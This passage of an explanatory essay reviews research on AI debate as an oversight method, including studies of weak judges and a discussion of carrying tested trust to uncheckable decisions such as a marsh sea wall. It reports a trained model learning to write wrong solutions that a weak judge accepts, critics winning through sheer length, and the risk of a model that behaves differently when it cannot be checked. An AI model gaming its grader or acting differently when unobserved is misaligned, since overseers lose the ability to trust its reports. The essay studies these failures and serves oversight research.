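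In early experiments, debate often helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but it helped much less when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the second setting with programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

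Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. When a weaker judge graded the model's solutions without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge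 favoured long answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate, the share who chose the right one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't rise when a single adviser argued for one answer. This is encouraging for disputes in which people start out wrong, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges also weren't experts, who may be harder to persuade. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

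Policy advice also involves value judgements, such as how much a town should pay now to protect people in 2080. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions and notes that nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy on them.

### Carrying trust to cases nobody can check

The accuracy figures for debate all come from questions whose answers the researchers knew. To use debate or any other explanation method on the sea wall decision, people would have to validate it on questions whose answers they can check and then trust that the results carry over to decisions they can't check.

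If a method gives the right explanation in all 300 cases checked, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below 1%, because a method that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 random cases without a failure only about 5% of the time. Applying that figure to the marsh assumes that the method is about as reliable on disputed decisions nobody can check as on the cases people checked, which requires that whatever made its explanations right in the tests still applies.

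The two reporters show how this can fail. If the experts were right in all 300 cases, the direct translator and the human simulator would both score 300. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards, even if the test had 3 million such cases.

A better test uses cases where something other than expert opinion showed that the experts were wrong, such as chess endings they misjudged until a tablebase corrected them, or conjectures they believed until a machine-checked proof refuted them. A reporter that copies the experts would fail this test. But Friedl and colleagues point out that the evaluator an agent learns to copy needn't be a person. A reporter could learn to predict the output of the tablebase or proof checker, and nobody knows how it would answer where neither is available.

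A method can also fail on a kind of case that the tests missed. The large rings that KataGo misjudges are in danger in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a random sample of 300 games would have at most a 26% chance of including such a game.

Canavan and colleagues measured how well one method carried over from easy cases to hard ones. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick out malicious computer commands. With a large language model, the probe ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. With a smaller model from the same family, the figure was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that works on easy cases can therefore work surprisingly well on hard ones, but the researchers could tell that the probe had done well with the larger model and poorly with the smaller one only because they had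 the correct answers. The experiments also didn't include a model that deliberately behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is able to check.

Extending trust gradually is safer. For the marsh, researchers could test the method on old coastal projects whose results the model hasn't seen, starting with results after one year, then five, ten and twenty. If the method was right 95% of the time at one year, 90% at five and 75% at twenty, nobody should rely on the 95% figure for a 60-year forecast. If it stayed near 95% throughout, the engineers would have a good reason to reconsider their objection, especially if the tests included projects where engineers had wrongly predicted that a marsh would drown.
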